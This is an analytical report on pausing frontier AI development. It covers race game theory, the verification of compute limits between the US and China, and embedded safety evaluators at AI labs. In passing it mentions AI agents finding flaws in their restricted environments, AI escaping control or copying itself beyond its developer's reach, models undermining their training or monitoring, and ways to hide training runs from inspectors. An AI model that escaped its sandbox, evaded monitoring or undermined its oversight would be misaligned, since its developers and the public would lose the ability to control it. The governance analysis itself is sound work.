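Faster safety research does not always justify a longer pause. At a cost of 1% a year, if the risk halves every six months, developers should end the pause after 2.2 years because most of the danger has gone. If the risk halves only every ten years, they should end it after about seven months because waiting reduces the danger too slowly. The longest worthwhile pause is about 5.5 years, which applies when the risk halves every four years or slightly faster. A 20-year pause at the same cost would be justified only if the starting risk were at least 54%. MIRI's team considers the danger that high, but many supporters of a shorter pause do not.

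The table's figures assume that nobody breaks the pause. Suppose instead that each year brings a 5% chance that a secret project builds superintelligence first, and that this would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe. With a 1% loss for each year of delay, the best pause then shrinks from 4.8 years to about 2.5.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent when deploying AGI, and that selfish actors who want to survive should accept more. Sharing safety methods could therefore persuade such an actor to deploy sooner, which would cancel some of the safety benefit.

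### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom asks how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence, leaving out future generations. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live, and that successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, raising their remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately is better for them than never launching it, as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. If success added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%.

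Developers can also launch later, when the risk is lower, and people who die in the meantime miss the benefits. If the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)],

or zero if this is negative. Here m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40) and m<sub>1</sub> is the risk afterwards (1/1,400). *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others.

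| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

With an annual death rate of 1/40, the formula gives a pause of about 2.4 years for a risk that starts at 15% and halves every two years. But that rate would mean 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own count is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, which is close to Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75%. That lower rate suits a pause of a few years better, and with it the formula gives about 5.9 years.

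Bostrom's conclusions depend as much on his values as on the death rate he uses. He shows that the best delay becomes shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better, or if society gives priority to people who are old, sick or poor. Carlsmith considers ignoring future generations a glaring moral omission, and giving them weight usually favours a longer pause. Bostrom acknowledges that he left them for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

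Even so, Bostrom's formula supports a pause of 2.4 years when the risk is 15% and halves every two years. That is the shorter of the two answers, but it is still more than twice Amodei's highest figure for the American lead over China, so an American developer could not safely wait that long unless China slowed down too.

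## Can a halt or a limit be verified?

If the United States and China agreed to slow down together, each would want to check that the other had done so. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries cannot yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but that about five years of serious effort would probably make this possible.

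Their conclusion rests on deliberately difficult assumptions: algorithms improve fast, developers can spread training over many small sites at little cost, and the agreement must also cover secret uses of AI by armies and intelligence agencies. But the five years begin only when governments start the work.

### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement could cover chips, data centres, training runs, research and the use of existing models. Chips and data centres are the easiest to check because they are physical. AI chips far outperform ordinary processors at training and running models, few factories can make them, and housing many of them requires a building with an unusual power supply. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms.

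A training run is hard to check because chips that train a banned model look much the same from outside as chips that serve customers. Research is harder still to check because a new idea may exist only in a few people's heads. Inspectors checking how people use existing models would have to distinguish an agent improving AI from one writing ordinary software.

A halt is easier to verify than pacing, though harder to agree on. Under a halt, any large training run is a violation, so inspectors only need to find it. Pacing allows large runs that meet safety conditions, so inspectors also need to know what each run contains and how the finished model behaves.

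Harack and colleagues are least hopeful about verifying agreements on weapons that use AI. They expect only limited verification even after five years of effort, because the devices move around and armies will not let rivals examine them. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported after the November summit falls into this category.

### Finding the chips

The main methods detect different things, and none is enough alone.

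| Method | What it can reveal | How a country could evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Where new chips go, and which are missing | Old stock, smuggling, powerful gaming cards | Feasible now for new chips; finding old ones takes a search |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres and new construction | Small or scattered sites | Governments can use them now |
| Reporting by the chip itself | Where a chip is and how its owner uses it | Tampering, or chips without the feature | Some features exist; new ones would take years |
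| Monitoring devices on the network | What a data centre computes | Hidden connections and undeclared sites | Perhaps months to build; untested at scale |
| Inspections and cameras | Chips that someone has added, removed or altered | Undeclared sites, or refusing entry | The tools exist; permission does not |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden stockpiles and forbidden research | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Quick to set up but unreliable alone |

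*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes starting with a central register of the main production sites in the chip supply chain. Inspectors would then install their own cameras in data centres to confirm that nobody swapped chips, tampered with them or changed the connections between them.

Even small gaps in a register could matter. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100s and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, 200,000 would be missing. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could complete a run at the upper limit of MIRI's draft treaty in about an hour and a half. Their power use, roughly 280 megawatts, would make them hard to hide. But an owner willing to wait three months would need only about 129 chips for the same run. These would use about 180 kilowatts, too little to stand out in satellite images, so inspectors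 would have to rely on the register or on someone revealing the run.

Chips could also report their own location and use. Scher and colleagues think updates to the software built into existing chips could provide some of this, but give it only a supporting role because of its limitations. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei backs a Chip Security bill in Congress, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. China would have reason to distrust such a feature. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine an advanced chip's whole structure without destroying it, so its maker would struggle to prove that it contained no hidden means of spying or sabotage.

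### Checking a computation without reading it

A government that knows where the chips are still has to find out what they do. Companies and armies will not show a rival their models, data or code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, describes an ideal system as one that proves compliance while both sides' most important secrets remain secure. Harack and colleagues propose to approximate this as follows:

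1. The two countries inspect the hardware in each other's data centres and then monitor it continuously.
2. Whenever a data centre runs a computation, its hardware produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string that works like a fingerprint. It reveals nothing about the code and data, but they cannot change later without failing to match it.
3. The operator sends the actual code and data to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
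4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprint and test whether the computation broke the rules. The other country can add secret tests of its own.
5. Only the results leave the building.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that can produce these fingerprints. Separate devices attached to the network could also produce them, and these can be much simpler than an AI chip, so both countries could examine them or make them together. Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and installing the devices might take as little as several months of focused work, though the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are still uncertain. The neutral data centre could also hold the secret text that a shared perplexity limit would need.

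Inspectors could check a sample of training segments rather than all of them. If a forbidden training run consists of 300 segments and inspectors examine a random 1% of all segments, they have about a 95% chance of examining at least one from that run. This helps only if they can recognize a forbidden segment. Unregistered chips produce no fingerprints, so the method also depends on finding the chips first.

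*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) describes six layers of verification, but says states could not confidently rely on them until researchers had made significant progress on several technical problems.

### What people can reveal

A secret project needs builders, suppliers and technicians as well as researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Scher and colleagues would use international interviews mainly to spot-check what governments report about their own countries. They expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would probably sign such a treaty only when many people were already worried about AI.

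Staff are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each person who knows about the project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one person will is 87% with 200 people and less than 10% with ten. A government could also choose loyal staff or threaten their families to discourage reporting. Harack and colleagues therefore advise against relying mainly on personnel, though personnel-based programmes are quick to start and could support other checks while engineers developed monitoring devices.

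### Embedded evaluators in practice

Embedded evaluators are the only form of verification that AI companies have begun to try on this scale. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to, according to The Indian Express. With the same access as an employee, an evaluator could compare the training schedule with the jobs running on the company's chips, ask staff about discrepancies, and judge whether the company's use of a new model during a waiting period was really for safety research. The evaluator could not see what another company or a secret government project was doing.

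Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four partners, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ considerably.

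| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Independent risk assessments | Six people, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine their training or monitoring | Six people for four months; selected models and records | Mostly pre-approved staff; OpenAI can withhold information |
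| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of the model and records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

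Anthropic has come closer to keeping the September promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover. Because METR has no access to model architecture, it might miss a design change that made training more efficient. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and one of them, Accenture, is not very independent. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has objected in an open letter to such commercial ties.

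OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of employee-like access, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety group, who points out that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees not on OpenAI's approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with Apollo's team without OpenAI hearing about it, which could discourage anyone with bad news. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

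The assessors have some protection. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers will therefore learn how much the restrictions affected the conclusions, but not always what the missing evidence was.

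The agreements' choice of tasks is a bigger problem for verifying a pause than their restrictions. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four firms has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If OpenAI announced another pause, the agreements would not assign any outsider to confirm it. There is already reason to want such a check. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

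### How better algorithms wear out a limit

Because algorithms improve, any fixed limit on training becomes looser over time. If their efficiency rises by a factor g each year, a run of fixed size becomes ten times as effective after

years = ln 10 / ln g.

The table also shows how many H100s, running for three months, would be needed to match what a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations achieves today. The number is currently about 129.

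| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a tenfold gain | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 43 | 14 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 21 | 4 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 13 | 1 or 2 |

MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after about 1.9 years a three-month run on 16 H100s could match a training run that the draft would ban today. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, that point could come after 11 months.

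Nobody knows which row of the table is right. The earlier estimates range from threefold a year for pretraining alone to tenfold for the whole process of building a model, and AI may have raised the rate since. If algorithms that improved threefold a year now improve twice as fast, they improve ninefold a year. But some improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so a small hidden cluster might benefit less than the table suggests.

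If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, governments would have to cut the limit on computing power by two-thirds every year to keep the same abilities out of reach. After four years the limit would be about an eightieth of its starting value, and inspectors would have to monitor universities and small firms as well as the leading companies. Governments could instead slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, as the draft treaty does, but research is much harder to verify than hardware.

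Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and AI agents that do research also run on chips. If governments could verify what chips were doing, they could limit the computing power for such experiments without knowing what every researcher was thinking. This may be a partial way to restrict research on algorithms, though it would work better against a large laboratory than against a small team that needed only a few machines.

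### From a few large sites to many small ones

At level 1 of the capability ladder, a few companies train the most capable models at a few enormous sites, so counting chips and monitoring those sites would cover most of the danger.

At level 2, a developer could declare that its chips were for serving customers, then use them to run AI agents that look for better algorithms. To detect this, inspectors would need records of what the chips had done, which is the part of verification that is not ready. Inspectors would also have fewer human witnesses. In the earlier example, if agents replaced most of the people on a 200-person project, the chance that somebody reported it could fall from 87% towards 10%.

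Speed becomes the main difficulty at level 3. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments might accept inspection more easily if it came some time after the activity it covered. A month's delay would do little harm while each new model takes many months to build, but would be far too long if AI could build its successor in a week. Verification has to work before level 4, because a holder of decisive power could refuse to admit inspectors.

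More capable AI could also help the inspectors, for example by reviewing code and records inside the neutral data centre, but experience so far is mixed. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

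Evaders could use AI to search for weaknesses in the monitoring devices, much as OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in their own restricted environments in September. Because an evader needs only one usable flaw, simple, single-purpose devices would be safer than complicated ones. Harack and colleagues also suggest running two independent systems in parallel so that one flaw does not defeat both.

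### What arms control suggests

Countries agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after they had spent decades solving the problem of how to verify it. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to endanger them seriously. Harack and colleagues expect governments to demand strong verification for AI because its strategic value may be so high.

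Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a player gets 5 by racing alone and 3 if both pause. If the other player detects the cheating in time and races too, the cheater gets only 1. Cheating is then worse on average than pausing once the chance of detection exceeds 50%. Detection only deters cheating if a response follows, and a government that feared permanent defeat would want much better odds.

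Nuclear inspections are the usual model for verifying limits on AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools one by one to see which could carry over. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas an AI chip looks the same whatever it has computed. A chip can, though, record its own use.

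The timing of checks would also have to differ from that of nuclear inspections. Nuclear inspectors plan their visits around the *breakout time*, roughly how long a country would need to build a weapon. A registered data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run at MIRI's upper limit in less than three hours, so occasional visits would be almost useless there. Monitoring would have to be continuous and raise an alarm quickly.

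The history of arms control also gives a reason to start developing verification tools before governments want a treaty. Late in the Cold War, new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements politically possible, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that similar tools would let the two countries slow down without trusting each other naively. This argument holds only if both governments would prefer a shared slowdown that they could verify, because better tools would not persuade a government that wanted to race anyway.

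### A convincing demonstration

The best evidence would come from a trial in which skilled attackers try hard to cheat. Two countries could equip a working data centre with monitoring devices and connect it to a small neutral one. The attackers, helped by the best available AI, would then hide forbidden training runs among ordinary work, falsify records and remove chips. Inspectors would try to catch them without knowing when the cheating would happen.

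The results would have to include how long detection took, whether any secrets leaked and how often the inspectors raised a false alarm. If the inspectors caught all of 30 independent attempts, that would be good evidence that they can detect at least 90% of attempts by attackers of that skill. Each false alarm could become an international accusation, and 1,000 monitored sites with one false alarm each per year would produce nearly three a day.

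To test whether inspectors would find an undeclared data centre, each government could hide a known number of chips in its own territory and see whether the other found them. A trial inside a declared data centre could not show this. If the search found large clusters but missed groups of a hundred chips, it would support a short halt more than a long one, because better algorithms make small groups more dangerous each year.

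Companies could run a simpler test much sooner. Anthropic plans to begin its delayed pretraining in January 2027. An evaluator who had monitored its training schedule and chip use throughout the delay could report publicly when the run began and what the chips had been used for in the meantime. METR's study ended before the delay began, so the test would work only if another evaluator had that access from November onwards.

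## Which strategies remain open at each capability level

Inspectors can deter cheating only if a cheater still has something to lose when caught. Two rivals that expect to deal with each other for years can keep an agreement without much trust, because a state that cheats this year can expect its rival to race next year. A capability that let the cheater dominate its rival permanently would remove that punishment. The strategies open to a company or state therefore depend partly on how close AI is to such a capability.

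### The argument that a pause is impossible

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, argues that nuclear restraint lasted because everyone understood that the game would continue, whereas a race to superintelligence has an *absorbing state*, a condition that nobody can leave once someone reaches it. The race reaches this state if, at some level of capability, the leader improves faster than its rivals can follow and they give up competing, even if the leader doesn't have total control of the world.

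The essay adds that a state could reach this level in secret. Everyone would notice a nuclear attack within minutes, but dangerous AI research can look like ordinary research, or even safety research, until it succeeds. A state therefore cannot estimate how likely its rival is to cheat, so the essay recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret. A state that pauses may regret it forever, while one caught cheating faces sanctions or an attack it can survive. The essay concludes that no rational state would pause, and that the least careful states are the most likely to break a pause.

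Players in a repeated game can cooperate even when the game is almost certain to end eventually. If it has a 5% chance of ending after each round, for example, they can still cooperate because they expect enough future rounds. The essay therefore overstates the theory when it says that cooperation requires some chance that the game never ends. A better argument, in one of its footnotes, is that a race to superintelligence would not end at random, because one player would choose to end it and would profit from doing so.

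The rule about regret is less convincing because it ignores how likely each worst case is. A commenter also pointed out that winning the race may not protect a state if its own AI escapes control. A state might therefore regret racing because its own system escaped, or regret pausing because a careless rival's system did. The rule gives little help in choosing between these two catastrophes, so the state still has to estimate their probabilities, at least roughly.

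### A repeated game with a point of no return

In an illustrative repeated prisoner's dilemma, two states each get 3 a round if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that cheats gets 5 once. Each state values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now.

Permanent restraint is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Cheating is worth only 5 + 9 = 14, because the state gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, when its rival races too.

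Now suppose that cheating has a probability h of winning outright, which ends the game and brings a prize worth 50. Restraint is better as long as

5 + h × 50 + (1 − h) × 9 < 30,

which means that h must be below about 0.39. If winning also carries a risk of losing control, the prize is worth less on average and the limit rises.

| What winning brings | Average value | Restraint holds while h is below |
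|---|---|---|
| 50 for certain | 50 | 0.39 |
| 50, or a 15% chance of losing 50 | 35 | 0.62 |
| 50, or a 15% chance of losing 250 | 5 | Any value |
| 1,000 for certain | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 1,000, or a 15% chance of losing 6,000 | −50 | Any value |

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* assumes an astronomically large prize. If the prize is worth 1,000, even a 2% chance of winning it is enough to break the agreement. But the agreement holds, however large the prize, if a catastrophe would be much worse than victory would be good. The same comparison decided the one-shot games. For a government that sees no risk of losing control, the rows where winning is certain to be good still apply, whatever its rival believes.

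The calculation so far includes only a state's own temptation to cheat, but the state may also fear that its rival will cheat and win. If this has a 5% chance of happening each round, and the loser gets nothing afterwards, restraint is worth about 21 instead of 30, and the limit on h falls from 0.39 to about 0.16. If the chance is above about 13% a round, restraint fails even for a state that could never win by cheating. A leader is therefore more tempted to cheat, and a follower has more reason to fear that its rival will.

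Detection matters because an undetected cheater can try again. A 5% chance of winning in each round becomes a 40% chance of winning at least once in ten rounds. More capable AI makes restraint harder to sustain because it raises both the chance that cheating wins and the fear that a rival will try it.

### When the race has already begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies states that are already racing and must decide when to deploy. Suppose success is worth 50, deployment costs 10, and the first system deployed has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each state 250. The state that deploys first expects 0.85 × 50 − 0.15 × 250 − 10 = −5. The other state faces the same catastrophe but has no chance of success, so it expects −37.5. Each state therefore prefers to deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

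A worse catastrophe does not change this. If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, going first yields −117.5 instead of −150, so it is still better by 32.5. The loss from catastrophe cancels out because both states suffer it whichever one deploys. Tan calls the range of cases where states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

The cost of catastrophe cancels out only if the rival deploys whenever the state waits. If both waited, each would get 0 in this example, which is better than −5, and the cost would matter again. Tan's model is therefore compatible with the models in which fear of catastrophe makes states pause. Those models describe a choice states make before the race or early in it, whereas Tan's describes the last stage, when waiting no longer keeps things as they are.

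This last stage is worse if a state believes it is more cautious than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 250 points, going first lowers the state's expected loss by 25 points compared with letting its rival go first. This added incentive to hurry grows with how bad the state thinks a catastrophe would be.

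Tan proposes that a developer deposit money, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, but admits that nobody could deposit enough to cover a global catastrophe. Tan also proposes that states agree to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need about 44% of it to eliminate the suicide region. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* tentatively suggests a similar arrangement, in which American and Chinese companies develop AI together so that neither country can win alone. Tan expects inspections to slow the race during development but to leave the danger of a final sprint. In Tan's view, only a shared prize would make that sprint less attractive.

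Some evidence also comes from an experiment with people, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback if they won. Players did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

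The effect of the opponent's last move is more reliable than the effect of being behind, which lost statistical significance in one version of the analysis. Both effects came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed. The 338 participants were also playing for themselves, and the risk did not threaten their opponents, so we can infer little from the experiment about how governments weigh extinction. Still, it gives a reason to expect that if one developer visibly lapses, others will follow.

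### How alignment and time change the choice

Which strategy works can depend on how hard alignment is and how much time is left to work on it. If alignment is fairly easy and very powerful AI is decades away, regulation and gradual cooperation have time to work and are less dangerous than a national race or a worldwide ban. If alignment is easy but such AI is only a few years away, a careful country's lead is worth more, because misuse and hostile rivals are greater dangers than loss of control. If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who wins the race, and a moratorium would be the best choice, though also the hardest to arrange.

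The most awkward case is when alignment is moderately difficult and there is little time, because developers might be unable to tell an aligned system from one that only appears aligned. Governments do not know which case they are in, so they have reason to prefer a strategy they can change later. Regulators can turn a pacing rule into a halt by repeatedly tightening its conditions. A secret national project is much harder to turn into cooperation, because it destroys the trust and openness that cooperation needs.

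*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, asks what states would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI. Its central assumption is that once AI removes the main bottlenecks in AI research, a country's progress in every strategic field depends on how good its best AI is at improving AI. The leader's advantage can then only grow, and the race ends in one of three ways:

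- One superpower gains permanent dominance over everyone else.
- AI escapes control and causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- A superpower that sees defeat coming attacks the leader's AI programme, and a major war follows.

An attack is most likely if progress is predictable or easy to observe, because the follower can then tell when its last chance has come. This complicates the case for openness, because one state can use the same information that lets two states trust an agreement to time an attack if the agreement fails.

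The three outcomes depend on the assumption that the leader's advantage keeps growing. So far followers have stayed within months of the leader, partly by imitating it. If they can stay that close after AI automates research, several states might reach very advanced AI at nearly the same time and remain rivals. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is much less confident about what happens if AI stops improving before it can automate its own research. It warns that weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate economic power and manipulate public opinion on a huge scale.

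### What other countries can do

Most countries cannot compete for the lead. In May 2025 the United States and China together had about 90% of the world's AI computing performance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. The Council expects that middle powers will never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself.

A few other countries can still slow the leaders. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are critical to the AI chip supply chain and could refuse to supply a project. Amadori and colleagues expect this power to fade within a few years as the superpowers build their own supply chains. Smaller nuclear states could threaten retaliation, but they would find it hard to define exactly what would trigger it and could not raise the pressure gradually.

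Amadori and colleagues call the remaining option, joining one superpower and hoping that it wins, the "Vassal's Wager". The patron has to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's independence when nothing forces it to. If the patron had a 50% chance of winning and independent chances of 85%, 80% and 80% of meeting the other three conditions, the wager would succeed about 27% of the time.

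Forethought, a research organisation, gives almost the opposite advice to democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. It thinks the United States will probably develop superintelligence but is not certain to beat China without help. It therefore advises these middle powers to help the United States and use its need for them as leverage. This is better than an unconditional alliance only if they get the benefits early. A promise of future protection is worth little once the United States no longer needs them, whereas chips on their own territory would be harder to take back.

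Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends that countries specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. According to Chatham House, full alignment guarantees access and lowers costs. However, a fully aligned country doesn't build its own speciality or gain bargaining power by pooling resources with others. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) finds that South Korea, Singapore and India keep some freedom of action by delaying commitments, aligning selectively and mediating between competing rules.

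Middle powers could also build AI together, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. A joint project would make them less dependent on the superpowers, but if it aimed for the frontier it would add another competitor to the race. They could instead form a coalition that restricts trade with any country that pursues superintelligence. All of these options are most useful at levels 1 and 2 of the capability ladder, while the superpowers still need other countries' factories, markets and support.

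### Level 1: AI assists researchers

At this level, a secret lead of a few months is unlikely to give either side a decisive advantage, so the threat of a renewed race can keep both sides to an agreement. A halt would also be easiest to verify, but governments have little incentive to stop a technology that still looks like a research tool.

Racing is easy for both leaders and followers because customers pay for better models. But it brings no lasting lead, since followers can copy much of what the leader discovers. Either can also keep to a pacing rule without losing much while its models remain below the dangerous thresholds.

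A developer can hold back on its own, but this achieves little, as Anthropic's delay of its first Claude model showed. Holding back has even less effect when the developer is behind, because the leader still has other competitors.

At level 1, the spread of the technology is hard to reverse. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded its weights, and chips that governments never registered are difficult to find later.

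### Level 2: people direct, AI does most of the work

Anthropic seems to be at the lower edge of this level, so the evidence from 2026 is most useful here. American companies have the money and data centres to keep racing for some years, and the government supports them. Racing passes the tests of incentive and ability, but it probably fails the test of purpose unless the leader later uses its lead for safety. A follower only a few months behind has more to gain from speed and, judging by the models, must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will stop.

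Pacing is the most promising strategy for a leader at level 2. It has already worked on a small scale, in steps of days or weeks. A slowdown of a year or more would need a law that binds all American companies, and either controls that slow China or China's agreement. China would be more likely to agree if it received some of the benefits, because a rule that only preserved the current ranking would give it a reason to cheat.

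A developer can still pause alone for a few weeks, and OpenAI's September pause shows that this can be long enough to find and repair serious faults. A unilateral pause is not yet a way to solve alignment. Few developers trailing the leader are far enough behind, or trust the leader enough, to have a good reason to stop alone.

A binding halt is not feasible for now, because neither government wants one and inspectors could not yet verify it. Both governments could still start preparing to verify a halt without deciding whether they want one.

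States would also have to agree on how a halt could end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

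The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so if a country outside the treaty began to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of it. Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's AI, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. That seems a weak restraint if a state thinks it is about to win permanently. MIRI's draft treaty, according to its *Summary*, also provides for orderly withdrawal, but it recognises a right to attack facilities developing superintelligence, so leaving would not make a project safe from former partners.

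Two steps at level 2 are hard to undo. One is starting a secret national project, which would make later inspections much harder to accept. The other is handing so much research to AI that people can no longer follow the research or continue it without AI. A company that still understands its own research can stop before level 3 knowing what work it is halting.

### Level 3: AI builds its successors

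The leader now has the strongest reason to race, because its chance of winning outright may rise month to month. It also has the least time to discover that its system is unsafe. Racing would work only if each AI built a successor that people could still control, and nothing observed in 2026 shows that this would happen.

A leader that pauses alone gains more from each month of the pause than it would have at level 2. If AI did safety research at ten times the earlier pace, a three-month pause would produce as much as 30 months of earlier work, provided people could trust the results. The pause would still have to end when the nearest follower caught up, unless that follower paused too.

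Pacing can work only if inspectors are already in place. A 60- to 90-day wait would slow the process greatly, but a regulator that first had to pass a law or negotiate access would act too late. Finke's four months' notice would also no longer help. A state that already owned enough chips would not have to build anything, and if progress were ten times faster, four months would bring as much of it as 40 months did before.

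Governments that had not prepared a halt at level 2 might still manage an emergency shutdown. Inspectors can confirm that a large data centre is powered down much more easily than they can check what it is computing. But the same chips serve customers, hospitals and armies, so governments could probably keep them off for days or weeks rather than years. A shutdown could give governments time to negotiate, but they would still need an agreement.

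A follower is in the most dangerous position because its chance of winning a race is small and shrinking, and holding back would leave its future to the leader's goodwill. It has good reason to want a halt or a share in the benefits, and it may turn to theft or sabotage if it gets neither. The leader would be wise to offer terms before the follower becomes desperate.

The hardest step to reverse is letting AI improve itself without requiring people to approve the next round, especially if it can copy itself to computers its developer does not control. A military attack on a rival's project would be almost as hard to reverse.

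### Level 4: one holder has decisive power

Rendall and colleagues describe a decisive advantage as replacing anarchy among states, where no authority stands above them, with hierarchy. The state that holds the advantage no longer needs to race. It can slow down, share the benefits or promise to stop, but nobody outside the country can make it keep that promise. Its restraint would last only as long as its government chose it or people inside the country could still limit that government.

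The other states have none of the four strategies left. They cannot win a race, their own restraint does not affect the outcome, and they cannot enforce a treaty. Any protection would have to come from arrangements they secured earlier and that the holder could not easily undo.

How people judge level 4 depends on whether they expect anyone to hold the power it brings. In a separate paper on expert views, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues distinguish a dominance doctrine, in which the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI can easily neutralise its opponents' defences, from an extinction doctrine, in which humanity probably loses control. Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine may want to reach level 4 first, while someone who accepts the extinction doctrine sees nothing to gain from doing so because they expect no country to hold the power at that level.

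### The four strategies compared

In the table, *E* marks entries based mainly on evidence, *M* those based mainly on models and *J* those based mainly on judgement. The level 4 entries follow largely from how the ladder defines that level.

| Level and position | Racing | Pacing | Unilateral restraint | Binding halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, leader | Open, but leads stay short (E) | Open at little cost (E) | Possible for months, with little effect (E) | Easiest to check, but little incentive (J) |
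| 1, follower | Open through imitation (E) | Open at little cost (J) | Little reason to choose it (J) | Little incentive (J) |
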